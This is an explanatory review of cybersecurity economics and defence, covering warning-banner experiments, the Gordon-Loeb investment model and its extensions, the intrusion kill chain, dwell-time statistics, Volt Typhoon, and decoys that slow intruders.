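In the 1990s American criminals cloned mobile phones, so that the owner of the original phone paid for the calls. Clarke reports that cloning cost as much as $800 million in 1996, its worst year, and that changes to the phone companies' systems then eliminated it. Researchers found no shift to the next most common fraud, signing up for service with false identification. Card thieves may have moved more readily because they could use the same list of card numbers online, while a cloner would have needed false documents and a new way of working.

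Neither case was an experiment, but researchers have run experiments on computer intrusions using honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to be attacked. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) randomly selected some honeypots to show intruders a warning after they broke in. The first trial used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

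The warning made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. During repeated intrusions, this effect was weaker on computers with fast connections, possibly because such machines are more useful for further attacks. A shorter intrusion helps a defender because it leaves the intruder less time to search. But the experiment did not follow intruders after they left, so it cannot show whether they gave up or went to another computer.

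The wording of a warning banner seems to matter. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Jones that compared three messages. An appeal to the intruder's conscience deterred intruders, but a threat of legal action and a vague threat were both followed by more commands. The threats may have provoked intruders, as Wortley had warned conspicuous security can, or worried intruders may have typed more commands to find out whether anyone was watching. In another experiment, a message about surveillance reduced the chance that intruders typed any commands during longer first visits. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that a further study by Maimon and colleagues found that a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders moved around the system or changed file permissions.

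Warning banners are cheap and rather weak, but they have the best evidence. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, considered only studies that measured cybercrime before and after a change and compared it with a similar control group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified. In these, banners had mixed effects on the number of intrusions but consistently shortened them. Banners also seemed to help against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. The number of these attacks had been rising, but it levelled off when banners warned young people against carrying them out.

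Broader reviews have not filled the gap. *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, by Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, reviewed 352 articles from computer science and criminology and found that most of the research uses only a few of the 25 techniques. *Threats to the Digital Ecosystem* (Mushtaq and Shah, 2025) analysed 617 journal records up to March 2025, but it maps which theories and topics appear together and does not estimate how much crime any measure prevents. Nobody has done for patching or login codes what van Ours and Vollaard did for immobilisers. A natural experiment may be possible where a software maker turns on a protection for some versions of its product before others.

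### When only one target will do

The car thief in these studies can usually find another car. Offenders move to other targets when they have a substitute that is nearly as good, and much of the benefit of raising the cost of an attack depends on their having one. A state attacker that wants the design of a particular weapon has no substitute if only one company holds it, so hardening that company cannot divert the attacker to a competitor. The attacker must either give up or try another method, another time or another place where the design is kept.

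After 1998, engine immobilisers stopped thieves from starting a new car without its key, so they stole keys from showrooms, restaurants and homes, or took the whole car away on a truck. About ten years after the immobiliser appeared, some learned to reprogram the car's electronics. Van Ours and Vollaard point out that this takes preparation and technical knowledge, which is a serious obstacle for an occasional thief. It would be a much smaller obstacle for an intelligence service, which can also wait longer.

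When an attacker can switch routes, the gain from hardening one depends on the cost of the next cheapest. Suppose a state can steal a company's designs through its email system for $2 million, through a supplier for $5 million, or by recruiting an employee for $6 million. If the company raises the cost of the email route by $18 million, to $20 million, the state switches to the supplier and pays $5 million, only $3 million more than before. To make the theft cost at least $10 million, the company has to harden all three routes.

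Attackers can also learn from repeated attempts on the same target. In *Deterring Cybertrespass and Securing Cyberspace*, a paper for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, Mary Manjikian (2016) compares intruders with people who try to cross a guarded border. They may go to another crossing point if they meet a wall, and they can learn where the defence is weak from each attempt, even a failed one. This would make persistence more effective than if every attempt had the same chance of success. Ten attempts at a constant 1 percent have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough to add one percentage point after each attempt, that chance rises to about 43 percent. However, the border comparison is only an analogy, and defenders can learn from failed attempts too.

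How many alternatives a state has to a hardened target depends on what it wants. If it wants a good jet engine and several manufacturers make one, it will likely target the least protected of them. A state that wants an AI model's capabilities may also be able to get them without stealing that model. But if it needs to know exactly how one adversary's radar works, better protection at other companies will not change its choice of target.

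## How much a defender should spend

Hardening every route into a company is expensive, and at some point another dollar of protection saves less than a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the standard model for finding that point. It represents the attacker as a fixed probability of attack. Later models include an attacker who responds to the defence, or a defender who learns from attacks, and can lead to very different conclusions about how much to spend.

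### Where another dollar stops paying

The model describes one company protecting one set of information. The chance that an attack succeeds, if the company adds nothing to its existing security, is v. The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, so without further spending the company expects to lose vL. If it spends z dollars, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the company gains

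**[v − S(z, v)]L − z**

which is the reduction in its expected loss minus the money it spent. The best z makes this as large as possible.

Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns, so each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. A simple form with this property is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. An extra dollar then reduces the expected loss by avL/(az + 1)². The company should keep spending until that reduction is worth exactly one dollar, which happens when az + 1 equals the square root of avL. The best spending is therefore

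**z = (√(avL) − 1) / a**

or nothing, if avL is 1 or less.

Suppose L is $10 million, v is 0.5 and a is 0.00001 per dollar. Then avL is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the company should spend about $607,000.

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100,000 | 25% | $2.5 million | $2.6 million |
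| $300,000 | 12.5% | $1.25 million | $1.55 million |
| $607,000 | 7.1% | $707,000 | $1.31 million |
| $1 million | 4.5% | $455,000 | $1.45 million |

The first $100,000 saves $2.5 million, but the seventh $100,000 saves only about $89,000. Spending too little is a more expensive mistake than spending too much. Spending $1 million instead of $607,000 raises the company's total cost by about $140,000, while spending only $100,000 raises it by almost $1.3 million. A company that is unsure of its figures should probably lean towards spending more.

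Under the form above, the most vulnerable information deserves the most money. Gordon and Loeb give another form, S = v^(az + 1), for which this is false. With the same a and a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect under this form. Their example is a company's plan to sell one of its business units, which so many people may know about that monitoring them all would cost more than it saved.

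### The 37 percent limit

For both forms, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. In the example, that ceiling is $1.84 million. It makes a poor budget because the best spending in the example is only 12 percent of the expected loss, and with S = v/(az + 1) it can never be more than 25 percent. If the company spent the full $1.84 million, its total cost would be about $2.1 million, some 60 percent more than necessary.

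The limit assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes and that the loss is not catastrophic; Gordon and Loeb exclude the protection of national assets. It also assumes that there are no fixed costs, so even a small amount of spending has some effect. If the company first had to pay $1 million for a monitoring centre, the best total spending would be about $1.6 million, or 32 percent of the expected loss.

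The limit does not hold for every form with diminishing returns, a question Gordon and Loeb left open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption of diminishing returns. In one of Hausken's cases, each extra dollar at first achieves more than the last, and later less. Willemson then built a counterexample that satisfies all the original assumptions and in which the best spending is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. It resembles a $5 million programme that would almost eliminate the risk if completed. With the L and v used above, the company should spend about $2.5 million on such a programme, which leaves a 12.5 percent chance of a breach. If a technical condition on how smoothly S changes is also relaxed, the best spending can approach 100 percent of the expected loss.

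Later proofs by Baryshnikov and Lelarge, which Ebel and Mitra (2022) cite in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, showed that the 37 percent limit holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This condition is doubtful when the attacker can switch routes, because the last dollars spent, which close the last route, may reduce risk the most. The limit is therefore not a safe guide against a determined attacker.

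### An attacker who keeps trying

Willemson pointed out that the model also ignores the increase in the attacker's costs. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who responds to the defence, using a simplified version of a weapons model first posed at RAND around 1951. The defender spends first. The attacker then observes s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and decides how many attempts to make at a cost of c each. One success is enough to obtain the gain G, so y attempts bring an expected profit of

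**G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy**

The attacker makes no attempt if s is at most 1 − e^(−c/G). When an attempt costs little (c) compared with the prize (G), this threshold is almost equal to c/G, so the rule is close to the attack condition with no penalty. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that lowers s to this threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

Suppose the company in the earlier example faces an attacker who would gain $1 million and pays $50,000 per attempt. The model allows fractions of an attempt.

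| Defender's spending | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 3.8 | 93% | $9.3 million |
| $293,000 | 12.7% | 7.4 | 63% | $6.6 million |
| $607,000 | 7.1% | 5.2 | 32% | $3.8 million |
| $925,000 | 4.9% | 0 | 0% | $0.9 million |

Moderate spending nearly doubles the number of attempts, because the attacker fails more often but still expects to profit from trying again. Ebel and Mitra compare this with an arms race, which ends when the attacker can no longer profit by continuing. The $607,000 that was best against a single attempt leaves a 32 percent chance of a breach by a persistent attacker. Another $318,000 would stop the attacks altogether. Mainly for this reason, the best spending in their model is generally higher than in Gordon and Loeb's, and it can approach the whole potential loss.

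The defender's best decision is always to go "all in" and pay the Price of Deterrence, to spend "some" and accept that attacks will continue, or to spend "none". Small differences can change the decision completely. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, each side has $100,000 at stake and an attempt costs $10,000. The best decision jumps from all in to none once the system's vulnerability, v, passes about 0.80, because deterrence then costs more than it saves and spending less achieves too little. A later version, *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023), has an example in which the best decision changes from all in to none and then, for extremely vulnerable systems, to some.

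Suppose that a state would gain $1 billion from the same company's secret and pays $1 million per attempt. The company then does best by spending nothing on defense. Deterring the state would cost $49.9 million, far more than the $10 million at risk. Spending $607,000 would cut the chance of a breach only from 99.9 to 98.6 percent, reducing the expected loss by about $122,000.

That conclusion assumes the defender can change only s. If another measure made each attempt ten times as expensive, the Price of Deterrence would fall to $4.9 million and going all in would become the best decision. The company's total cost would fall by about $5 million, so it could pay almost that much for the measure and still save money. Against a persistent attacker, raising the cost of each attempt may therefore be worth far more than it appears in a model with only one attempt.

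This calculation assumes that the defender knows the attacker's potential gain and cost per attempt, and a small error can be expensive. If the company spends $925,000 but the attacker's gain is actually $1.2 million, the attacks resume and the chance of a breach is 17 percent. Spending another $200,000 would have prevented the attacks. Since defenders can only estimate these figures, it makes sense to add a margin to the Price of Deterrence. The model also treats attempts as independent, so an attacker who learns from failure would be harder to deter.

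### Waiting to see where attacks come

Even a defender with the right total budget may not know which weakness to fix. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2010), Böhme and Moore examine when it is sensible to leave some weaknesses alone until someone exploits them. In their model, the attacker always uses the cheapest method if it is profitable. The defender has a rough idea of what each method costs the attacker but may rank the methods in the wrong order. After each round, the defender sees which method the attacker used and can buy a defence against it.

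Their numerical example has 25 possible threats to an asset worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. The level of uncertainty measures how far the true costs may differ from these estimates.

| Uncertainty | Defences, if the defender can buy only once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
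|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With a little uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 percent because less money goes to defences that nobody would have attacked. With a lot of uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to buy gives up, since any one defence is likely to be in the wrong place. A defender who can add defences later still has reason to start. Böhme and Moore conclude that a breach is not necessarily a sign of incompetence. They also find that when uncertainty is moderate, large up-front costs favour buying somewhat more protection at the start.

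British banks had a similar difficulty with card fraud. They correctly expected that PINs would reduce fraud in shops, but much more fraud moved online than they had forecast. Many banks later began giving customers devices that check the PIN for online payments.

Waiting suits a bank because each fraud is small compared with the bank's business, and the bank eventually notices it. Waiting works much less well for the owner of a single valuable secret, because the first theft may cause nearly all the loss and the owner may never learn how the thief did it. Such a defender has to find its weak points before an attacker does. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include secure software engineering before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's cost.

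### What organisations buy

Security chiefs rarely have the numbers these models need. For *The Defender's Dilemma*, a RAND study, Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 security chiefs. The chiefs disagreed about whether their organisations spent enough, and most had no way of knowing. They worried more about damage to reputation than about direct costs, although reputational damage is among the hardest losses to estimate. Most would have spent any extra money on people rather than tools.

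Libicki and colleagues used the interviews and a review of security products to build a model of an organisation's choices from 2015 to 2025. The organisation tries to minimise the sum of its losses, its spending on security and the inconvenience that security causes. "External hardness" is the chance of keeping an attacker out of the network, and "internal hardness" is the chance of stopping an attacker who gets in from doing serious harm. If an organisation has an external hardness of 0.6 and an internal hardness of 0.5, one attack in five succeeds.

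The organisation first trains its staff, which raises external hardness. If that is not enough, it buys security tools, which raise internal hardness. It can then restrict the devices that employees connect, and finally isolate its most sensitive networks from the internet, which reduces the value at risk. The measures come in this order because organisations are more reluctant to adopt the later ones, which make daily work harder.

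These measures greatly reduced losses in the model, but using them cost about one-third as much as the losses they prevented. Small organisations gained most from limiting the number of connected devices, while large ones needed the full range of measures. Software quality also mattered a great deal, though organisations can do little about it themselves.

In the model, tools that attackers can learn to evade lost much of their value over time. By the tenth year, only one of the 12 most useful tools was of this kind, and it had just come onto the market. Better management of how computers are set up, for example, keeps its value longer than a product that tries to recognise an attacker's behaviour. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions about tools and was not measured, but it is a good reason to consider how long a defence will work as well as how well it works today.

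Libicki and colleagues also assume that hackers usually gain much less than their victims lose. If that is true, deterrence is often worth paying for in Ebel and Mitra's model, because the defender has more at stake than the attacker. The assumption is less plausible when the attacker is a state, which may value a stolen design far more than the company that made it does. Libicki and colleagues accept that a system must be nearly impenetrable to be secure against a determined state intelligence service.

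Small companies may not be able to choose how much they spend in total. Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, found that the small and medium-sized companies they worked with generally had a fixed budget to divide among competing measures. Beyond its price, a measure may have the drawback of slowing employees down, and employees who find ways round it weaken the protection the company has paid for.

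### Losses that fall on other people

All of these models minimise the defender's own costs. A breach can also harm customers whose data the thief takes, or other companies that the thief reaches through the victim's network. A company that leaves out such losses will spend too little from society's point of view, as Gordon, Loeb and co-authors showed in a later extension of their model.

Suppose a breach would still cost the company in the first example $10 million, but would also cost other people $30 million. Using the full $40 million as L raises avL to 200 and the best spending to about $1.31 million.

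| | Company counts only its own loss | Company counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $607,000 | $1.31 million |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| Expected loss to the company | $707,000 | $354,000 |
| Expected loss to others | $2.12 million | $1.06 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $3.44 million | $2.73 million |

The higher spending saves society about $707,000 but leaves the company about $354,000 worse off. Better information about its own risks would not persuade the company to spend the extra money, because spending $607,000 is already best for its owners. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes this kind of underinvestment as rational.

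*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, from the Bank of Canada, gives another reason why firms may spend too little on security. Clients cannot observe how much a firm spends, so spending more may not attract more business. The Bank's model supports two remedies: a regulator can require a minimum level of security, or the law can make firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. Liability does not require the regulator to know how much protection a dollar buys, but it works only if the firm can pay. A company with $15 million in assets has little reason to fear a $40 million claim more than a $15 million one.

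Some security spending harms others by sending attackers to them. Ebel and Mitra cite work by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that companies invest too little or too much depending on how their spending affects others. Companies may spend too much on visible protection that only sends thieves to other targets, and too little on measures that catch thieves or protect customers.

The gap between private and social spending can be much wider when the attacker persists. In the example of the state attacker, the company would spend nothing, because deterrence costs $49.9 million and its own loss is only $10 million. If the theft would cost the country $100 million, deterrence would be worthwhile for the country but not for the company. A small fine or subsidy would not change the company's decision, since each dollar it spends reduces its own expected loss by only about 20 cents. Somebody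 else would have to pay about $40 million of the cost, or the company would have to become liable for at least half of the country's loss.

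## Detecting intruders before they reach their goal

Intrusions often take days or months, though the models of security spending treat an attack as a single event that succeeds or fails. A defender who discovers an intrusion partway through may still prevent the loss. Libicki and colleagues counted this ability as internal hardness in their RAND cost model. In the attack condition, detection lowers p and also raises C when attackers have to replace their tools.

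### Two dilemmas

Defenders have to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. Schneier adds that attackers can choose when and how to attack. If a large organisation has 500 machines exposed to the internet, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent.

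*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) argues that intruders face a dilemma too. An intruder leaves many traces, and the defender needs to notice only one to start a response. Each further machine the intruder enters adds more traces, so a large intrusion is more likely to be detected than a small one.

Both dilemmas can be real because they describe different parts of an intrusion. An attacker trying to get in can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, but once inside has to avoid notice at every step, and one mistake may be enough to end the operation. Bejtlich accepts that this advantage depends entirely on how much the defender can see, and that security teams often cannot control this because other departments own the computers.

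### The stages of an intrusion

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages. It calls the sequence a "kill chain", after the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What the defender may see |
|---|---|---|
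| Reconnaissance | Researches the target and its staff | Unusual visits to the company's website |
| Weaponization | Hides an exploit and a backdoor, a program that gives later access, in an ordinary-looking file | Nothing at the time, but the file may contain traces of how the attacker made it |
| Delivery | Sends the file by email, website or USB drive | A suspicious message |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw, or a careless click, to run the hidden code | A program behaving abnormally |
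| Installation | Installs the backdoor | New files and changed settings |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to the infected machine through an outside server | Unusual traffic leaving the network |
| Actions on objectives | Explores the network, collects files and sends them out | Records of who opened or copied what |

The attacker has to complete every stage, so blocking any one of them stops that attempt. An alarm at a late stage means the earlier stages have already succeeded, so Hutchins and colleagues want analysts to work backwards from each alarm to find out how the intruder got that far. When a defence blocks an attack early, they want analysts to work out what the attack would have done next.

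Their main evidence is a series of emails that Lockheed Martin's staff received in March 2009. The first appeared to be about an aerospace conference and carried a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. The second came a day later, with a different subject and different recipients but the same sender and the same backdoor. The third, on 23 March, looked unrelated: a blank message titled "Celebrities Without Makeup", with a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day Microsoft publicly acknowledged ten days later. The analysts still recognised it because the attackers had reused the backdoor, its control server and an internet address from the second email. The zero-day was probably the most valuable part of the attack, but it failed because the attackers had not replaced the parts that were easier to change.

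Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have no inherent advantage, because they must reuse tools and servers to keep intrusions economical. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one case, which the defenders picked themselves and which cannot include any intrusions they missed. The attackers could also have removed the links with fairly little money and effort by renting new servers and altering the backdoor.

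### The chance of passing unseen

Suppose an intruder needs to take eight steps inside a network, such as logging in to one machine after another, and the defender's sensors have an independent 25 percent chance of detecting each step. The chance of completing all eight undetected is 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent, so even sensors that miss most steps would detect about nine intruders in ten.

If half of all intruders are invisible to every sensor and the other half still pass unseen 10 percent of the time, the overall share that pass unseen is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 55 percent. Part of this increase comes from the drop in the average chance of detection, from 0.25 to 0.125 per step. But even if the sensors caught each step of a visible intruder with probability 0.5, which would restore the average to 0.25, about half of all intruders would get through.

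The 10 percent figure holds only if a miss at one step does not make a miss at the next more likely. In practice it often does, because many devices cannot run the usual detection software. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the Google-owned security company's annual review of the breaches it investigates, describes attackers who carry out almost the entire operation from edge devices and other network equipment, without touching the monitored computers. In such an attack, the same blind spot covers all eight steps. Hypervisors, the programs that run several virtual computers on one machine, are another blind spot. Mandiant found that attackers can copy a virtual computer's disk through the hypervisor without logging in to that computer.

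Missed detections are also correlated because intruders can practise against packaged tools, as Schechter and Smith warned. In *The Problem with Automated Defenses* (2009), Bejtlich calls automated defences the easiest to penetrate for this reason. An intruder who finds a way past a product can probably use it wherever the victim relies on that product.

A defender with blind spots gains little from better sensors in places it already monitors. Doubling the detection rate for visible intruders lowered the share who pass unseen only from 55 to 50 percent. Monitoring enough neglected devices to cut the invisible share of intruders from half to a quarter would lower the share who pass unseen to about 33 percent.

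An alarm is useful only if the defender can evict the intruder in time. Suppose each of the eight steps takes a day and the intruder has the files at the end of the eighth.

| Time needed to evict | Alarms that come early enough | Intruders who succeed, if all are visible | Intruders who succeed, if half are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | Days 1 to 8 | 10% | 55% |
| 3 days | Days 1 to 5 | 24% | 62% |
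| 6 days | Days 1 and 2 | 56% | 78% |
| 8 days | None | 100% | 100% |

Taking six days to respond loses most of the benefit of the sensors. But a hurried response can fail too, because the defender's dilemma also applies to eviction, where a single missed backdoor lets the intruder back in. If there are three backdoors and a search has an 80 percent chance of finding each one independently, the chance of finding all three is only 51 percent. After a failed eviction, the intruder also knows to hide better. Mandiant reports that backdoors planted in hypervisors routinely survive clean-ups and restarts, which is one reason to rebuild systems periodically even when nobody has found an intruder.

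### What a discovery costs the attacker

Once defenders can recognise a feature of an attack, they can block the attack, and the attacker has to change that feature. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security analyst David Bianco, ranks such features by how much trouble changing them causes the attacker. Mandiant had just published detailed evidence about a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army. Bianco noticed that defenders were discussing the group's long list of domain names but paying little attention to the data on the behaviour of its more than 40 tools.

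| What the defender recognises | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| The hash of a file, a short code computed from its contents | Change a single bit of the file |
| An IP address | Connect from another address |
| A domain name | Register and host a new one, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces on the network or a computer, such as a stray space in a tool's web requests | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure it |
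| A tool, even after moderate changes | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| A technique, such as logging in with stolen password hashes instead of passwords | Learn a different way of working |

Bianco thought that an attacker who lost many techniques at once would have to start from scratch or give up. His ranking is a practitioner's judgment, and he did not measure how much each loss sets attackers back. The ranking is plausible for attackers who bring their own tools, provided defenders respond before the attacker has finished using them.

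As with Schechter and Smith's software flaws, the attacker's cost also depends on how many defenders act on the discovery. Suppose an attacker spends $200,000 on a tool and uses it against 40 companies. If one company recognises the tool and quietly blocks it, the attacker loses one target. If that company shares what it found and the other 39 also block the tool, the attacker has to spend about $200,000 more on a replacement.

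The pyramid ranks discoveries by the attacker's effort, but the defender's effort matters too. A matching hash is almost never a false alarm, but a rule that detects intruders' behavior can also flag legitimate users, who do many of the same things. If a company's administrators run 10,000 commands a day and a rule wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 3,650 false alarms a year. An intruder who runs eight commands, each with a 25 percent chance of setting off the rule, adds two real alarms on average. The rule will probably flag the intruder at least once, but an analyst still has to pick out the real alarms from the false ones.

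*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents a method meant to make the detection of techniques accurate and hard to evade. Decoys produce fewer false alarms because employees have no reason to touch them.

### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated, the median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, but it has fallen steeply over the long term. The table combines Mandiant's figures as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*, by SecurityWeek, and by Mandiant's parent, Google Cloud (2024).

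| Year | Median dwell time in days |
|---|---|
| 2011 (first report) | 416 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Even ten days may be too long. Google Cloud reported that Mandiant's red teams, testers who act as attackers, take five to seven days on average to reach their objectives.

The fall also exaggerates how much better defenders have become, because ransomware attackers announce themselves when they demand payment. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. SecurityWeek noted that the median for ransomware in 2021 was four days in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If every ransomware intrusion lasted four days and every espionage intrusion lasted 122, an increase in ransomware from 40 to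 60 percent of cases would lower the median from 122 days to four, even though nobody had detected anything sooner. Victims would not necessarily be better off, since a ransomware attacker can do great damage in four days.

Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant then investigated, so the median dwell time excludes intruders whom nobody has found. Better detection can therefore raise the median for a while, as defenders uncover intruders who have been inside for years. Mandiant thinks the rise in 2025 probably reflects the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The median in both groups was 122 days. The data cannot show whether there were more such intruders or whether companies had become better at finding them. More encouragingly, companies found the first evidence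 themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024.

The longest intrusions continue after many companies have deleted the logs of how they began. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so they cannot find out how the intruder got in or what it took. Mandiant advises them to send logs to a central store immediately, to keep administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, and to raise an alarm if a device stops sending logs, because an intruder may switch off logging to hide.

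In many ransomware attacks, one group breaks in and another takes over. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may still wait before doing damage, so defenders often have longer than 22 seconds. But they can no longer leave a minor malware alert until the next morning on the assumption that nobody dangerous has access yet.

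### Intruders who use the victim's own tools

Volt Typhoon is a difficult case for all of these methods. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the Chinese group's entry into critical infrastructure on Guam and the US mainland from mid-2021. Microsoft judged, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The joint advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* reports that American agencies later saw signs that the group had kept its footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years.

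The group "lives off the land", using the administrative tools already on the victim's computers instead of bringing its own. It logs in with real employees' accounts and studies each organisation beforehand to adapt to its habits. Defenders who search for unfamiliar files and programs may find nothing. They can detect little except IP addresses, at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, and behaviour, at the top.

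Blocking the addresses Volt Typhoon connects from achieves very little. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that security researchers at Black Lotus Labs found the group connects through chains of hijacked routers and other devices, which it can replace in less than two minutes. Sessions last about four hours, and the group cleans up afterwards. A defender can still look for unusual behaviour, such as an administrator's account copying the password database from a machine it has never used. To notice this, the defender needs to know what administrators normally do and have someone investigate the false alarms.

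An intruder can stay in a network for five years even if defenders have some chance of discovering it each month. If that chance is 5 percent, the intruder has about a 5 percent chance of lasting 60 months. A group that entered 200 networks would then still be in about nine of them after five years. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims and does not regard its list as complete. The five-year cases may therefore be the few that went undiscovered among a much larger number of intrusions, though a persistent blind spot would explain them equally well.

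The risk of detection seems to make Volt Typhoon work harder. Michael Horka, who led the Black Lotus Labs research, said the group devotes considerable effort purely to making its operations hard to discover and trace. It also keeps spending resources on its access after it gets in, according to Industrial Cyber's *Global security partners issue cybersecurity advisory on state-sponsored Chinese hacker group*. Yet when American and allied agencies warned about such hijacked networks in April 2026, they called them a low-cost and low-risk way to connect, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Both descriptions can be true because developing the methods and collecting the devices takes a lot of work, but the group can spread that work over hundreds of victims, so each additional intrusion takes little extra effort.

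The intruder's goal determines how late a discovery can still be useful. If Volt Typhoon is preparing for a future crisis, it has to stay hidden until the crisis comes, so evicting it after five years may still prevent the worst damage. A spy who wants one document has succeeded as soon as the copy leaves the network. A defender does better against such a spy by putting its best sensors next to the document and making any large transfer slow enough to interrupt.

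## Slowing and misleading intruders

A slow file transfer delays a thief even if nobody is watching. Other measures also use up an intruder's effort without blocking anything. In *Sludge for Good*, Dykstra, Shortridge and colleagues (2022) call such measures "sludge". They took the word from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who use it for friction that keeps people from getting what they want, such as the laborious steps to cancel a subscription. In the attack condition, sludge mainly raises C.

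### What sludge costs each side

Sludge can cost an attacker money, time, information or peace of mind. It usually costs the defender's own side something too.

| Measure | What the intruder does | What the intruder loses | What honest users and administrators pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpit, a system that answers very slowly | Waits for each reply | Time | Slow service for anyone caught in it by mistake |
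| Decoy machine | Scans and attacks a machine with no real use | Time and secrecy | Work to set it up and keep it convincing |
| Decoy credential | Tries a planted password or key | Secrecy, and often access | Work to track the plants and keep staff away from them |
| Decompression bomb, a small file that expands enormously | Steals the file and opens it | Time, memory and disk space | Care that nobody opens it by accident |
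| Extra login checks | Has to steal or fake a further proof of identity | Time and information | A few seconds at each login |

The balance between the two sides depends on where the defender puts the friction. Dykstra and colleagues point out that slowing only remote connections would not affect employees on site. But it would slow employees who work from home.

They also describe a laboratory test in which decoys delayed their network traffic. The average attack took 688 seconds instead of 243, and attackers succeeded less often. Blocking the attackers reduced their success further but used up less of their time. Delay is therefore a poor substitute for effective blocking, and is most useful where the defender cannot block the attack or wants time to respond.

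Few studies measure the burden of deception on both defenders and attackers. One team found that its decoy files and credentials added 13 to 15 percent to the system owner's overhead, but did not measure the burden on attackers. Emmanuel Macron's campaign created false email accounts and documents before the 2017 French election to slow down Russian hackers. The stolen emails later posted online included forgeries, but no official analysis estimates how much time the hackers lost.

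### Professional testers among decoys

The best evidence on decoys comes from an American experiment with more than 130 professional red-team testers, whose design Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe in *The Tularosa Study*. Each tester worked alone on a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attack on them failed. The researchers told some of the testers with decoys, and some of those without, that there might be deception on the network, which made four groups.

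Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed a full day's work by 123 of the testers. Their measures included the use of EternalBlue, a well-known Windows attack that worked on several of the real machines.

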